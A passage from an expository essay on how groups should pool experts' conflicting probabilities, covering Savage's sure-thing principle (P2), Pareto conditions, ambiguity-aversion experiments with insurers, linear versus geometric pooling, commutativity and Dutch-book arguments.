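Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, drops P2 for both the group and its members. Their preferences must still be complete, transitive and continuous, satisfy a strict form of statewise dominance, and obey the independence axiom for lotteries with known odds. Zuber also assumes the stronger Pareto condition and diverse tastes, meaning that for each person there are two payoffs that everyone else considers equally good but that person does not. The group can then satisfy these conditions only if every member maximizes expected utility and they all have the same probabilities.

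This is worse than the earlier results in one respect, because the conflict can arise even among people with identical beliefs if they are cautious. Suppose both partners value an act at 90% of its utility in the worse of two states plus 10% of its utility in the better one. A plan gives Rodrigo a utility of 10 and Stefan 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it is dry. Each partner values the plan at 1 and would prefer a sure 2, so the Pareto condition favours giving each of them a sure 2. But if the partnership adds up its members' utilities, the plan gives it 10 in either state and the sure payoffs give it only 4, so dominance favours the plan.

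Zuber's proof generalizes this example. Imagine everyone's utilities in a table with a row for each person and a column for each state. The Pareto condition lets the group evaluate an act row by row, first finding its value to each person. Dominance lets the group work column by column, first finding how good the outcome is for the group in each state. The two methods give the same ranking only if the group's value is a sum of separate contributions from all the cells. Any such sum satisfies P2, so the other conditions together imply P2. The theorem assumes diverse tastes, so it doesn't apply to the concert committee, whose forecasters share a utility function. That is why the committee could use the lowest-value rule without violating the Pareto condition or dominance.

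### Groups that do not rank every pair of acts

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives up completeness instead, and allows preferences to violate transitivity too. Each person has a number c(p) for every probability measure p, which is zero for the measures they find most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. They consider f at least as good as g if, for every p,

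(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p).

An implausible p can therefore count against f only if f does much worse than g under p. These preferences still satisfy P2, because a payoff that f and g share adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

If tastes are diverse and the group satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Any probability measure the group finds most plausible must then also be most plausible to every member with a positive weight. Suppose Rodrigo's single most plausible chance of rain is 30% and Stefan's is 31%. Even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as his own, the group must give one of them a weight of zero.

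The group has more room for compromise if each person instead has a set of plausible measures and considers f at least as good as g only when it is so under all of them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) explains that a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues lets the group give everyone a positive weight as long as they all share at least one plausible measure. But Kurata and Nakamura show that this depends on ignoring people who withhold judgement. They consider a further condition that if nobody finds f at least as good as g, the group must not either.

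In their example, Ann and Bob both think that the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to Ann if the probability of A is 0.8, and 10 to Bob if it is 0.2. The new condition therefore forbids the group from finding the status quo at least as good. Yet the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so a group that weights Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo whatever the probability of A. Ann and Bob have the same set of plausible measures, but they rely on different measures in it to reach the same verdict.

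## Should a group satisfy P2 when its experts disagree?

A group that doesn't want fixed weights has to reject at least one of the three conditions, and many economists would reject P2. In their view, a group has a good reason to violate it when its experts disagree. The argument has three premises:

1. When the experts disagree, the group may have no good reason to adopt any single probability measure.
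2. It then counts in an act's favour if the act has the same expected utility whichever expert is right.
3. Changing a payoff that two acts share can take this advantage away from one act and give it to the other, but P2 requires their ranking to stay the same.

In the urn problem, expert 1 is certain that the balls that aren't red are black, and expert 2 is certain that they are yellow. Both value a bet on red at 1/3, but they disagree about a bet on black. If both bets also pay 1 for a yellow ball, the experts agree that "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 but disagree about "red or yellow". A group that gives enough weight to agreement among its experts will therefore prefer red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which violates P2.

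### Is it an advantage?

The third premise is arithmetic, but the other two are open to dispute. Crès and colleagues defend the first. In their example, a decision maker is considering a business venture that will fail if the climate warms by three or four degrees, and the experts disagree about how likely that much warming is within ten years. If the experts can't agree on a probability, she may wonder why she should be confident in any one probability, and it may be safer to allow for several.

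But Crès and colleagues also describe a way to reach a single probability. Suppose exactly one expert has the true probabilities, and the group can say how likely each expert is to be that one. The group should then average the experts' probabilities, weighted by these likelihoods, and it will satisfy P2. In the urn problem, however, nothing indicates which expert is more likely to be right, so a group that can't assign a probability to yellow may find it just as hard to assign one to expert 2 being right.

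A defender of P2 might say that the second premise seems weaker than it first looks, because the bet on red is no safer on a single draw.

 

It differs from the bet on black only in that its chance of winning is more certain. Both bets pay either 1 or nothing, and if the experts are equally likely to be right, each has a one in three chance of winning.

The case is different if the group makes the same bet on 300 draws from the urn, replacing the ball each time. Betting on red will win about 100 times, while betting on black will win either about 200 times or never. A group for which each extra win matters less than the last should then prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" (about 200 wins) to "red or yellow" (about 100 or 300). These preferences are consistent with P2, because the payoffs are now total winnings and the group is averse to risk about the total. Real disagreements often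 affect many outcomes at once, so some of the appeal of the second premise may come from cases like this, which give no reason to violate P2.

The group also uses its experts oddly on a single draw. Expert 1 thinks black is better than red by 1/3, and that "black or yellow" is better than "red or yellow" by 1/3. Expert 2 thinks the opposite in both cases, also by 1/3. The group sides with expert 2 in the first choice and with expert 1 in the second, although each expert sees the same difference between the options in both choices.

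P2 requires a group to compare its options only by these differences. Someone who rejects P2 can answer that the group should also give weight to how low each option's expected utility could be. If the group bets on black and expert 2 is right, it has no chance of winning. If it bets on "red or yellow" and expert 1 is right, it still has one chance in three, but "black or yellow" would have guaranteed two in three.

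### What people do with conflicting forecasts

Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 professional actuaries, all members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged significantly higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain. They also charged more when the uncertainty came from experts' conflicting forecasts than from an imprecise forecast.

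*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar study of 80 insurance professionals in the United States. The participants imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. In one version, two risk-modelling firms both put the annual probability of damage at 1%. In another, one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. In a third, both gave a range from 0.5% to 2%. Average premiums for one-year contracts were 30% higher when the firms disagreed than when both said 1%, and 25% higher when both gave the range. The difference between premiums when the firms disagreed and when both gave the range was not statistically significant.

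Averaging alone would produce much of these increases, even though they look like aversion to ambiguity. The researchers chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. The ordinary average is 1.25%, so an insurer who pooled linearly with equal weights would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, and might raise the premium by 25%. The researchers ran a check based on the ordinary average, but they mistakenly put the expected loss at $1,125. Median premiums rose by between 50% and 92.5%, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

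Other explanations don't involve a violation of P2. With 1,000 homes, one firm's estimate implies about 5 claims a year and the other's about 20, so an insurer who is averse to risk about the total has a reason to charge more, as with the 300 draws. The insurers may also have lost confidence in the firms. In the fire scenario, 58% agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same figure, compared with 20% when the figures differed.

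Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found no general aversion to disagreement. They asked 61 civil engineering students in Paris to make hypothetical choices between sure losses and risks of losing €1,000. In some questions, two experts gave probabilities that were 10 percentage points above and below a midpoint. In others, both experts gave the whole range between those probabilities. The researchers used the answers to work out which known probability of loss each participant would have found equally bad, and built an index on which zero means no aversion to ambiguity. The average was 0.00 for conflicting estimates and 0.06 for imprecise ones, and only the second differed significantly from zero.

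Some disagreements worried the students even less than a known risk did. On average, they treated a known 10% risk of losing €1,000 as equivalent to a sure loss of €146. When both experts said "between 0% and 20%", the figure rose to €221. When one expert said 0% and the other said 20%, it fell to €102. Baillon and colleagues think that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain, which would also give experts an incentive to exaggerate their certainty. A group that gave such extra weight would not have fixed weights, but it could still satisfy P2, as the clinic with two doctors did. In a second experiment, 61 students in Rotterdam again showed no significant overall aversion to conflict. But when the experts said 40% and 60%, the students treated the loss as if it had a known probability of 54%, above the experts' average of 50%.

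None of these studies tested P2 directly, because none asked for two choices that differed only in a shared payoff. Even a clear violation wouldn't show whether the person had a good reason for it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who published a critique of the research on ambiguity aversion in 2009, think that people learn to be suspicious when someone else can manipulate the odds, and then carry the habit over to experiments where nobody can. If so, Ellsberg's choices are understandable mistakes. The same suspicion might be sensible towards experts who have something to gain from the group's decision, but P2 doesn't prevent the group from acting on doubts about their honesty.

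### Rules that become available without P2

A group that gives up P2 can instead keep a fixed set of weightings and evaluate each act using the least favourable one. Yang considers a group that satisfies the Pareto condition and Monotonicity and is ambiguity averse, meaning that whenever two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Yang shows that such a group satisfies Weak Commutativity exactly when it uses a rule of this kind.

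Crès and colleagues reach the same family of rules from a condition on a single profile. They consider groups and experts who value each act at its lowest expected utility over a set of probability measures. The condition is that if every expert values f at least as highly as a weighted average of their own values for some other acts, the group must value f at least as highly as the same weighted average of its own values for those acts.

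To see why the condition runs in only one direction, suppose expert 1 is certain of state 1 and expert 2 is certain of state 2. Each values a bet on the state they are certain of at 1 and a bet on the other at 0, an average of 1/2. Both also value a sure payment of 1/2 at 1/2, so the group must value the sure payment at least as highly as the average of its values for the two bets. A cautious group may value each bet at 0, because either expert could be wrong. The condition allows this, and it also allows linear pooling, which uses a set containing only one weighting.

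For two experts whom the group trusts equally, the rule takes a simple form in Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*. They introduce a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how much the group dislikes conflict. When each expert gives precise probabilities, the group's value for an act is

(1 − α) × (the average of the experts' values) + α × (the lower of their values).

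With α = 0, this is linear pooling with equal weights, and with α = 1 it is the lowest-value rule. Gajdos and Vergnaud want a group to be able to distinguish two experts who both say that half of future winters will be snowy from a pair where one says a quarter and the other three quarters. Linear pooling with equal weights treats these cases alike. A ski resort investor with α = 1/2 would value a bet on a snowy winter at 1/2 in the first case and 3/8 in the second.

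Caution may not suit every disagreement. Under the rules Yang calls "dual-self", which combine the choices of Optimism and Pessimism and include the median, a group can be cautious about some disagreements and hopeful about others. In another of Yang's examples, a group gives 80% of the weight to two trusted experts and 20% to two others. Within each pair, either expert's share can range from a quarter to three quarters. The group uses the least favourable split for the trusted pair and the most favourable for the other.

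Suppose the two trusted experts put the probability of an event at 0.2 and 0.8, while the two less trusted experts both say 0.5. The group assigns a value of 0.38 both to a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and to a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. If the pairs swap estimates, so that the less trusted experts disagree, the group values each bet at 0.53. Yang suggests that disagreement between the trusted experts makes the group anxious, while disagreement between the others can't distort its beliefs much, so the group can enjoy the more hopeful view. This may describe some people well, but it is harder to defend as advice, since the pleasure of a hopeful belief doesn't make either bet more likely to win.

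The economist Lorenzo Stanca proposed a smoother kind of rule in 2021. The group transforms each expert's valuation with a curve that flattens as valuations rise, takes a weighted average, and reverses the transformation. If the curve is the square root, for example, the group's value for an act with nonnegative payoffs is

(w₁√EU₁ + w₂√EU₂ + … + wₙ√EUₙ)².

With equal weights, the urn group values a bet on red at 1/3 and one on black at 1/6, but it values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at about 0.62, so it still violates P2. Unlike the lowest-value rule, this rule takes account of how many experts hold each opinion. If nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, a bet on it is worth 0.36. If one expert says 0.4 and nine say 0.1, the bet is worth 0.12.

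This rule satisfies both unanimity conditions but violates Weak Commutativity. If two equally weighted experts value an act at 1 and 0, the group values it at 1/4. Suppose everyone agrees that a gamble is equally likely to yield that act or a sure 1. Weak Commutativity would require the group to value the gamble at 0.625, halfway between 1/4 and 1. But the experts value it at 1 and 1/2, so the rule gives a group value of about 0.73. The chance of a sure 1 makes the group less cautious about the experts' disagreement.

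### When the group abandons its own plan

The most serious reply is that a group that violates P2 can make a plan and then want to change it, even though it had allowed for everything it learned. Suppose the urn group uses the lowest-value rule, and after someone draws the ball, the group will hear whether it is yellow. If it is not, each expert conditions on the news. Expert 1 already thought yellow was impossible, so Expert 1's probabilities don't change. Expert 2 thought every ball was red or yellow, and is now certain that the drawn ball is red.

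| Bet | Values before the draw (expert 1, expert 2) | Lowest | Values after "not yellow" (expert 1, expert 2) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3, 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1 | 1/3 |

Before the draw, the group prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the ball turns out to be yellow, the two bets pay the same. If it isn't, the group prefers "red or yellow". So the group starts with a bet that it will want to exchange whenever the exchange would make a difference.

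This can cost it money. Suppose the group takes "black or yellow" and pays 0.1 to switch to "red or yellow" if it learns that the ball is not yellow. It ends up with 1 if the ball is yellow, 0.9 if it is red and −0.1 if it is black. If it had chosen "red or yellow" at the start, it would have had the same payoff for a yellow ball and 0.1 more for a red or black one.

A different way of updating would not solve the problem. The group could ignore expert 2 after learning "not yellow", since expert 2 had given that news a probability of only 1/3. It would then stay with "black or yellow", but it would want to abandon the bet on red that it had preferred to a bet on black before the draw. Once yellow is ruled out, both pairs of bets reduce to the same choice between red and black. The group planned to have red in one pair and black in the other, so any single ranking it adopts after the news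 will conflict with one of its plans.

A group that satisfies P2 has a single ranking given "not yellow", and it can follow its plans by using that ranking when the news arrives. If it pools linearly, this means conditioning the probabilities it has already pooled. (It can still contradict itself if it goes back to the experts after the news and pools their new probabilities with the old weights.)

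### Can the group avoid the loss?

One answer is that the group should keep to its plan. If it chose "black or yellow" because that bet was worth 2/3 whichever expert was right, it can refuse to switch, and it never pays the fee. Its choice between red and black after the news depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover affect their decisions. The economist Mark Machina had answered a similar objection in 1989. He argued that someone who violates P2 thinks the value of a payoff in one state depends on the payoffs in others, so insisting that they ignore a payoff once it becomes impossible begs the question.

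Machina's answer shows that keeping to the plan is coherent, but the group still needs a reason to do it when the time comes. Both experts valued "black or yellow" at 2/3 when the group chose it, but they no longer agree, because one of them now thinks the bet is certain to lose. A group can commit itself to the plan more easily than an individual can, because a committee can sign a contract or pass a resolution that it can't easily reverse.

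A group that can't bind itself could instead predict what it will do and choose accordingly. If it knows that it will switch to red after "not yellow", it can take "red or yellow" at the start and save the fee. But then it would rather not hear the news. Without the news, it could keep a bet that it values at 2/3, but with the news it can expect only the equivalent of "red or yellow", which it values at 1/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard such behaviour as absurd. Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that it reflects a trade-off that ambiguity-sensitive people naturally face. The group pays to avoid the information only because its later preferences will differ from its present ones, much as someone might pay to keep temptation out of the house.

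A third approach is to choose the group's set of probability measures so that its plans and later choices never conflict. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets do this. For the urn group, such a set includes a measure that combines expert 1's certainty that the ball is not yellow with expert 2's certainty that any ball that isn't yellow is red. This measure makes red certain, so the lowest value of "black or yellow" falls to 0. The group now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the news, which avoids the reversal. But it violates the Pareto condition, because it would also choose a sure 0.1 over "black or yellow", which both experts value at 2/3.

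When the experts disagree only about the event that the group learns about, as in Weak Commutativity, the set is already rectangular and this problem doesn't arise. Otherwise, a group that uses the lowest-value rule must commit itself in advance, pay to avoid information, or overrule its unanimous experts. This is a strong reason to satisfy P2, but only for a group that expects to learn something and to be able to act on it. If the committee signs a contract for the hall today and can't cancel, it has no later choice to make.

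### Does a requirement on one person bind a group?

Savage's businessman is one person with one set of opinions, and even if P2 is a good rule for each person, it isn't obvious that it is a good rule for a group. Each expert in the urn problem satisfies P2, but a group can lack a property that all its members have. For example, three people can each have transitive preferences while a majority of them prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x.

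The argument from lost money does apply to groups, because it doesn't depend on who places the bets. A company that pays to reverse its own decisions loses money just as a person would. We hold boards and executive committees liable for what they do collectively, and Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that such practical arguments give groups some responsibility for how they pool their members' opinions. A board that manages other people's savings would find it hard to excuse an avoidable loss by saying that its advisers disagreed.

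But this argument gives a group a reason to be consistent only if the group acts as one agent over time. Two agencies that consult the same experts once, about unrelated decisions, have no common plan to protect. The argument is also weaker for a committee whose members will change before the news arrives, unless the new members inherit its commitments.

### Diamond's objection about fairness

The economist Peter Diamond gave a different reason for groups to violate P2 in 1967. He was criticizing Harsanyi's theorem about people with different interests. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Carla and Dev, with equal claims to it. It can toss a fair coin and choose any of these plans:

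| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Carla | Carla |
| Plan 2 | Carla | Dev |
| Plan 3 | Dev | Carla |
| Plan 4 | Dev | Dev |

Plans 2 and 3 give each patient a fair chance, so the hospital might prefer plan 2 to plan 1 and plan 3 to plan 4. But plans 1 and 2 both give Carla the kidney on heads. If Dev gets it on heads instead, plan 1 becomes plan 3 and plan 2 becomes plan 4. So if the hospital prefers plan 2 to plan 1, P2 requires it to prefer plan 4 to plan 3.

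A defender of P2 can say that "Carla gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a better outcome than "Carla gets the kidney because the hospital chose her". The plans then no longer share an outcome on heads, so P2 doesn't apply. This is the same move as treating regret as part of a payoff, and it also risks making P2 empty, although including fairness in a description of what happened seems much less strained.

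The objection doesn't apply when a group pools experts' beliefs. The concert committee has one utility function, and its takings are worth the same to it whichever forecaster was right. Giving the kidney to Rodrigo or Stefan leaves the other without one, but booking the hall doesn't deprive either of them. A group with a low tolerance for conflict, of the kind α measures, would value tossing a coin to decide whose advice to follow because it is cautious about who is right, even though the toss might look like a fair compromise.

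Fairness matters only if the members care about having their opinions followed, as shareholders or citizens might. Members then value the same decision differently, so the group no longer has the single utility function that the argument for linear pooling requires.

### Savage's own rule for groups

For groups like the concert committee, Savage himself proposed the "group minimax rule" rather than averaging, and Stone offered an alternative to it. Under Savage's rule, each member's best option is the one with the highest expected utility by that member's probabilities. The member's *loss* from any other option is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. The group chooses the option whose largest loss to any member is as small as possible.

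In the concert problem, Rodrigo's best option is the park, at 109, and his loss from the hall is 9. Stefan's best option is the hall, at 100, and his loss from the park is 10.5. The rule therefore selects the hall. Savage also allowed the group to choose at random. If it chooses the park with probability 6/13, each forecaster has an expected loss of about 4.8, compared with a largest loss of 9 if it always chooses the hall.

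Savage's rule resembles the lowest-value rule, but it treats shared payoffs differently. Suppose all the available options have the same payoff on a dry day. Raising that payoff increases a member's expected utility by the same amount for every option, including the best one, so the losses and the choice stay the same. In the urn problem, the largest loss is 1/3 for red, black, "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". The group is therefore indifferent in both choices, as it would be under linear pooling with equal weights. The rule depends only on differences between options, so it doesn't produce Ellsberg's pattern here.

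It gives up a ranking that stays the same when the list of available options changes. Suppose the committee could also hold the concert in a marquee. This would bring in nothing in heavy rain, because the marquee would flood, 180 in light rain, because people would come in for shelter, and 104 on a dry day.

| | Value to Rodrigo | Value to Stefan | Rodrigo's loss | Stefan's loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
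| Park | 109 | 89.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Hall | 100 | 100 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Marquee | 112 | 82 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The marquee has the largest loss of the three, so the committee won't choose it. But adding it as an option raises Rodrigo's loss under the hall from 9 to 12, so the committee now chooses the park. If the committee chooses at random, the probability that it picks the park rises from 6/13 to 8/13.

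With three experts, even choices between two acts can form a cycle under Savage's rule. Suppose the experts value one act at 1, 2 and 3, a second at 2, 3 and 1, and a third at 3, 1 and 2. If the group chooses the first act over the second, no expert loses more than 1. If it chooses the second, one expert loses 2, so the group chooses the first. In the same way, it chooses the second over the third, and the third over the first. Savage's rule therefore violates P1, because it doesn't give the group a transitive ranking of all acts, and so it isn't an aggregation rule in Yang's sense. P2 is a condition on such a ranking, so the argument for linear pooling doesn't apply to Savage's rule.

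Savage also admitted that the rule is undemocratic, since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or all but one do. An opinion pool with equal weights gives every member's opinion the same weight, and it ranks the park and the hall the same way whether or not anyone can offer a marquee.

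## Learning an event changes how far each expert should be trusted

When a group that pools linearly learns that an event has occurred, it can either condition its pooled probabilities on that event or average its experts' updated probabilities with the old weights. Yang has an example in which these two procedures give very different answers.

Alice and Bob advise a health department, which trusts them equally. Alice thinks a disease outbreak is unlikely but is certain that any outbreak would be mild. Bob is certain that there will be a severe outbreak. Everyone then learns that there is an outbreak, but not how severe it is.

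| | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The same pool, conditioned on an outbreak | 0 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Alice after the news | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob after the news | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal-weight pool of their new opinions | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the department pools first and then conditions, it gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/11. If Alice and Bob condition first and the department then pools, the probability is 1/2.

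### How conditioning changes the weights

The difference comes from the weights. Under a linear pool, the group's conditional probability of A given E is

P(A | E) = [w₁P₁(A and E) + … + wₙPₙ(A and E)] / [w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)].

Each expert's probability for "A and E" equals Pᵢ(E) × Pᵢ(A | E). Substituting this gives

P(A | E) = w₁′P₁(A | E) + … + wₙ′Pₙ(A | E), where wᵢ′ = wᵢPᵢ(E) / [w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E)].

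So the conditioned pool is still a weighted average of the experts' conditional probabilities, but with new weights. We multiply each expert's old weight by the probability the expert gave the event, then rescale the weights so they sum to one. Alice gave an outbreak a probability of 0.1 and Bob gave it 1, so their weights change from 1/2 each to 1/11 and 10/11. Pettigrew credits the formula to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in *On the accuracy of group credences* (2016).

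The formula is Bayes' rule if we read an expert's weight as the probability that that expert alone has the true probabilities. Bob thought an outbreak ten times as likely as Alice did, so learning that one has occurred multiplies the odds in Bob's favour by ten.

Suppose the department can fund either local clinics, worth 1 in a mild outbreak and nothing in a severe one, or a hospital ward, worth 0.3 in any outbreak. Neither is worth anything without an outbreak. Before the news, the clinics are worth 0.05 and the ward 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165, so the department prefers the ward. P2 requires it to prefer the ward given an outbreak too, whatever value the two options share without one. After the news, the ward is worth 0.3. The clinics are worth 1/11 with the revised weights, so the department still prefers the ward, but they are worth 1/2 with the old weights, so it would switch to the clinics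 and violate P2.

P2 only relates preferences that a group holds at one time. But if the department learns of an outbreak and acts on its earlier ranking conditional on an outbreak, it has to revise its weights.

### Commutativity and dictatorship

*Commutativity* requires that the order of conditioning and pooling never matter. In Yang's framework, it applies to every profile and every event E that all the experts consider possible. The group must rank f at least as high as g given E exactly when it would do so if the experts had conditioned on E before the group pooled their opinions. The statistician Albert Madansky introduced the idea in 1964 under the name "external Bayesianity". Stewart and Ojea Quintana explain in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that Madansky wanted outsiders to be able to treat a group with common interests as a single Bayesian.

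Linear pooling almost never meets this standard. With two experts, the two routes to a probability for A differ by

(w₁′ − w₁) × (P₁(A | E) − P₂(A | E)).

This is zero only if the weights don't change or the experts agree about A given E. The weights stay the same only if the experts gave E the same probability or one of them already had all the weight.

Genest showed in 1984 that a group satisfying both Commutativity and linear pooling must ignore all but one of its experts. The outbreak example proves this. If Alice has weight w, the probability of a mild outbreak is 0.1w / (1 − 0.9w) when the group pools first and w when it conditions first. These are equal only if w is 0 or 1. With more experts, we can give any one of them Alice's opinion and all the others Bob's, and the same calculation shows that this expert's weight must be 0 or 1. Since the weights sum to one, one expert has weight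 1 and the rest have weight 0.

Yang's Theorem 4.3 gives the same conclusion without assuming P2 or that the group has a probability measure. With at least four states, a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and Monotonicity also satisfies Commutativity only if it always follows the same expert. This follows from another of Yang's results, which uses a weaker requirement called *Moderate Commutativity* that applies only when all the experts gave the same probability to the event they learn. With at least four states, the rules that satisfy this requirement and the two unanimity conditions are exactly the linear pools with fixed weights. Full Commutativity implies the moderate version, so the rule must be a linear pool, and the outbreak example rules out all linear pools except those that always follow one expert.

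### Why geometric pooling commutes

An expert who conditions on E divides the probability of every state in E by the same number, Pᵢ(E). In a geometric pool, this divides the product for each of those states by Pᵢ(E) raised to the expert's weight. That factor is the same for every state in E, so rescaling removes it. The result is therefore the same whether the experts condition before pooling or the group conditions afterward.

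Suppose Alice and Bob held less extreme opinions:

| | None | Mild | Severe | Mild, given an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| Geometric pool | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

If they conditioned first, both methods would give a mild outbreak a probability of 0.5. If the department pools first, only the geometric pool still gives 0.5. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling is the only pooling formula that always commutes with Bayes' rule. This doesn't conflict with Yang's theorem, because geometric pooling violates the Pareto condition and Monotonicity.

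But geometric pooling gives no answer in Yang's original example. Bob gives zero probability to "none" and "mild", and Alice gives zero to "severe", so all three products are zero. Replacing the zeros with tiny probabilities doesn't help much, because the answer then depends on their relative sizes. If Alice's probability for a severe outbreak and Bob's for a mild one are equally tiny, the department's probability for "mild" after the news is about 0.24. If Bob's is a hundred times as large as Alice's, it is about 0.76, even though both numbers may be too small for anyone to estimate.

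The second table also shows that the geometric pool doesn't account for how well each expert predicted the outbreak. Bob thought an outbreak was nine times as likely as Alice did, and one occurred. The linear pool therefore shifts from equal weights to 0.9 for Bob and 0.1 for Alice, while the geometric pool keeps the weights equal.

### A sure loss

Dietrich thinks linear pooling has a serious fault, which is that it makes the group "statically rational, but dynamically irrational". The group maximizes expected utility at each moment but doesn't revise its beliefs by conditioning. Cailin O'Connor, Sanford Goldberg and Alvin Goldman write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2024) that someone can typically "Dutch book" such a group, meaning sell it a series of bets that together are certain to lose it money. Russell and colleagues extend the Dutch-book argument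 from individuals to groups and conclude that groups should update by conditioning.

We can build such a series for the health department if it keeps equal weights after learning. It begins with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, so these two bets seem fair:

- For 40, it sells a bet that pays 440 if the outbreak is mild. If there is no outbreak, the bet is void and the department returns the 40. The price is 1/11 of the prize, which is its probability for "mild" given an outbreak.
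- For 99, it buys a bet that pays 180 if there is an outbreak. The price is 55% of the prize.

If there is an outbreak, the department consults Alice and Bob again and now gives "mild" a probability of 1/2. It therefore considers 220 a fair price for a bet that pays 440 if the outbreak is mild, and buys one.

| Department's gain or loss | None | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the first bet on "mild" | 0 | −400 | 40 |
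| Buys the bet on an outbreak | −99 | 81 | 81 |
| Buys a bet on "mild" after the news | 0 | 220 | −220 |
| Total | −99 | −99 | −99 |

The department loses 99 whatever happens. It pays 180 more for the last bet than it received for the same bet earlier, and the bet on an outbreak spreads this loss over all three states. If a group's later probability were too low instead of too high, reversing the purchases and sales would produce a sure loss.

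If the department revises its weights, nobody can guarantee it a loss this way. After the news it still gives "mild" a probability of 1/11, so it won't pay more than 40 for the last bet. More generally, every bet it considers fair, before or after the news, has an expected value of zero under its original probabilities. A series of such bets can't lose money in every state, because that would make its expected value negative.

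### Which assumption should go?

Yang replies to Dietrich and to O'Connor and colleagues that Commutativity is the mistake. If the department hears only the experts' opinions after the news, it knows that Alice is certain the outbreak is mild and the other expert is certain it is severe, and equal confidence in the two is reasonable. If it also heard their earlier opinions, it knows that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less and to be less confident that the outbreak is mild. Combining the opinions before the news uses different information from combining them afterward, so there is no reason to expect the same answer.

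This is a good argument against Commutativity, but a group that knows the earlier opinions and keeps the old weights still loses 99. The reply therefore works only if the group also uses the reweighting formula.

Pettigrew sets out the choice as four claims that usually can't all be true:

1. Each expert should update by conditioning.
2. The group should update by conditioning.
3. The group's probabilities should always be a linear pool of the experts'.
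4. The weights should not change when the experts learn something.

Pettigrew accepts the first two claims because of arguments that conditioning is the best way to make one's probabilities accurate, and thinks these arguments apply to groups as well. The third has a similar defence. Suppose we score probabilities by how close they are to the truth, for example by squared distance. If the group's probabilities are not a weighted average of its members', there is some weighted average that every member expects to score better. Pettigrew rejects the fourth claim because a weight that partly reflects an expert's reliability should rise when that expert turns out to have given a high probability to the truth.

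Pettigrew seems right to reject it. P2 isn't the source of the problem, since a group that gives up P2 can end up abandoning its plans however it updates. Nor is linear pooling, because a group that conditions its linear pool in the ordinary way avoids the sure loss.

Changing the weights after learning an event is consistent with the result that P2 and the unanimity conditions require fixed weights. That result covers the different profiles a group might hear before it learns how any of the experts' predictions turned out, and the group must start from the same weights for each profile. Once it has heard one profile and learned an event, it conditions the probabilities it already has. Under monotonicity, the clinic could not change a specialist's weight because of what another doctor said, but the health department can still change Alice's weight because of what she said and what then happened.

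The group needs to remember what its experts said before the news. Suppose instead that Alice had originally been certain of a mild outbreak, and Bob had given 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a severe one. After the news, they would hold the same opinions as in Yang's example, but the revised weights would be 10/11 for Alice and 1/11 for Bob. No formula that uses only the experts' current opinions can produce both sets of weights. More generally, Dietrich notes that letting weights depend on current opinions does not restore Bayesian updating unless one person has all the weight.

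This is a real problem for some groups. A board whose members update privately and then vote afresh at each meeting may have no record of their earlier probabilities. Someone could also exploit the missing record. According to Stewart and Ojea Quintana, Dietrich and List worry that people could manipulate a group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. A person who wanted the department to prepare for a mild outbreak could announce the outbreak before the department first consulted Alice and Bob. The department would then give "mild" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/11. It can protect itself by asking the experts what probabilities they would have given the day before.

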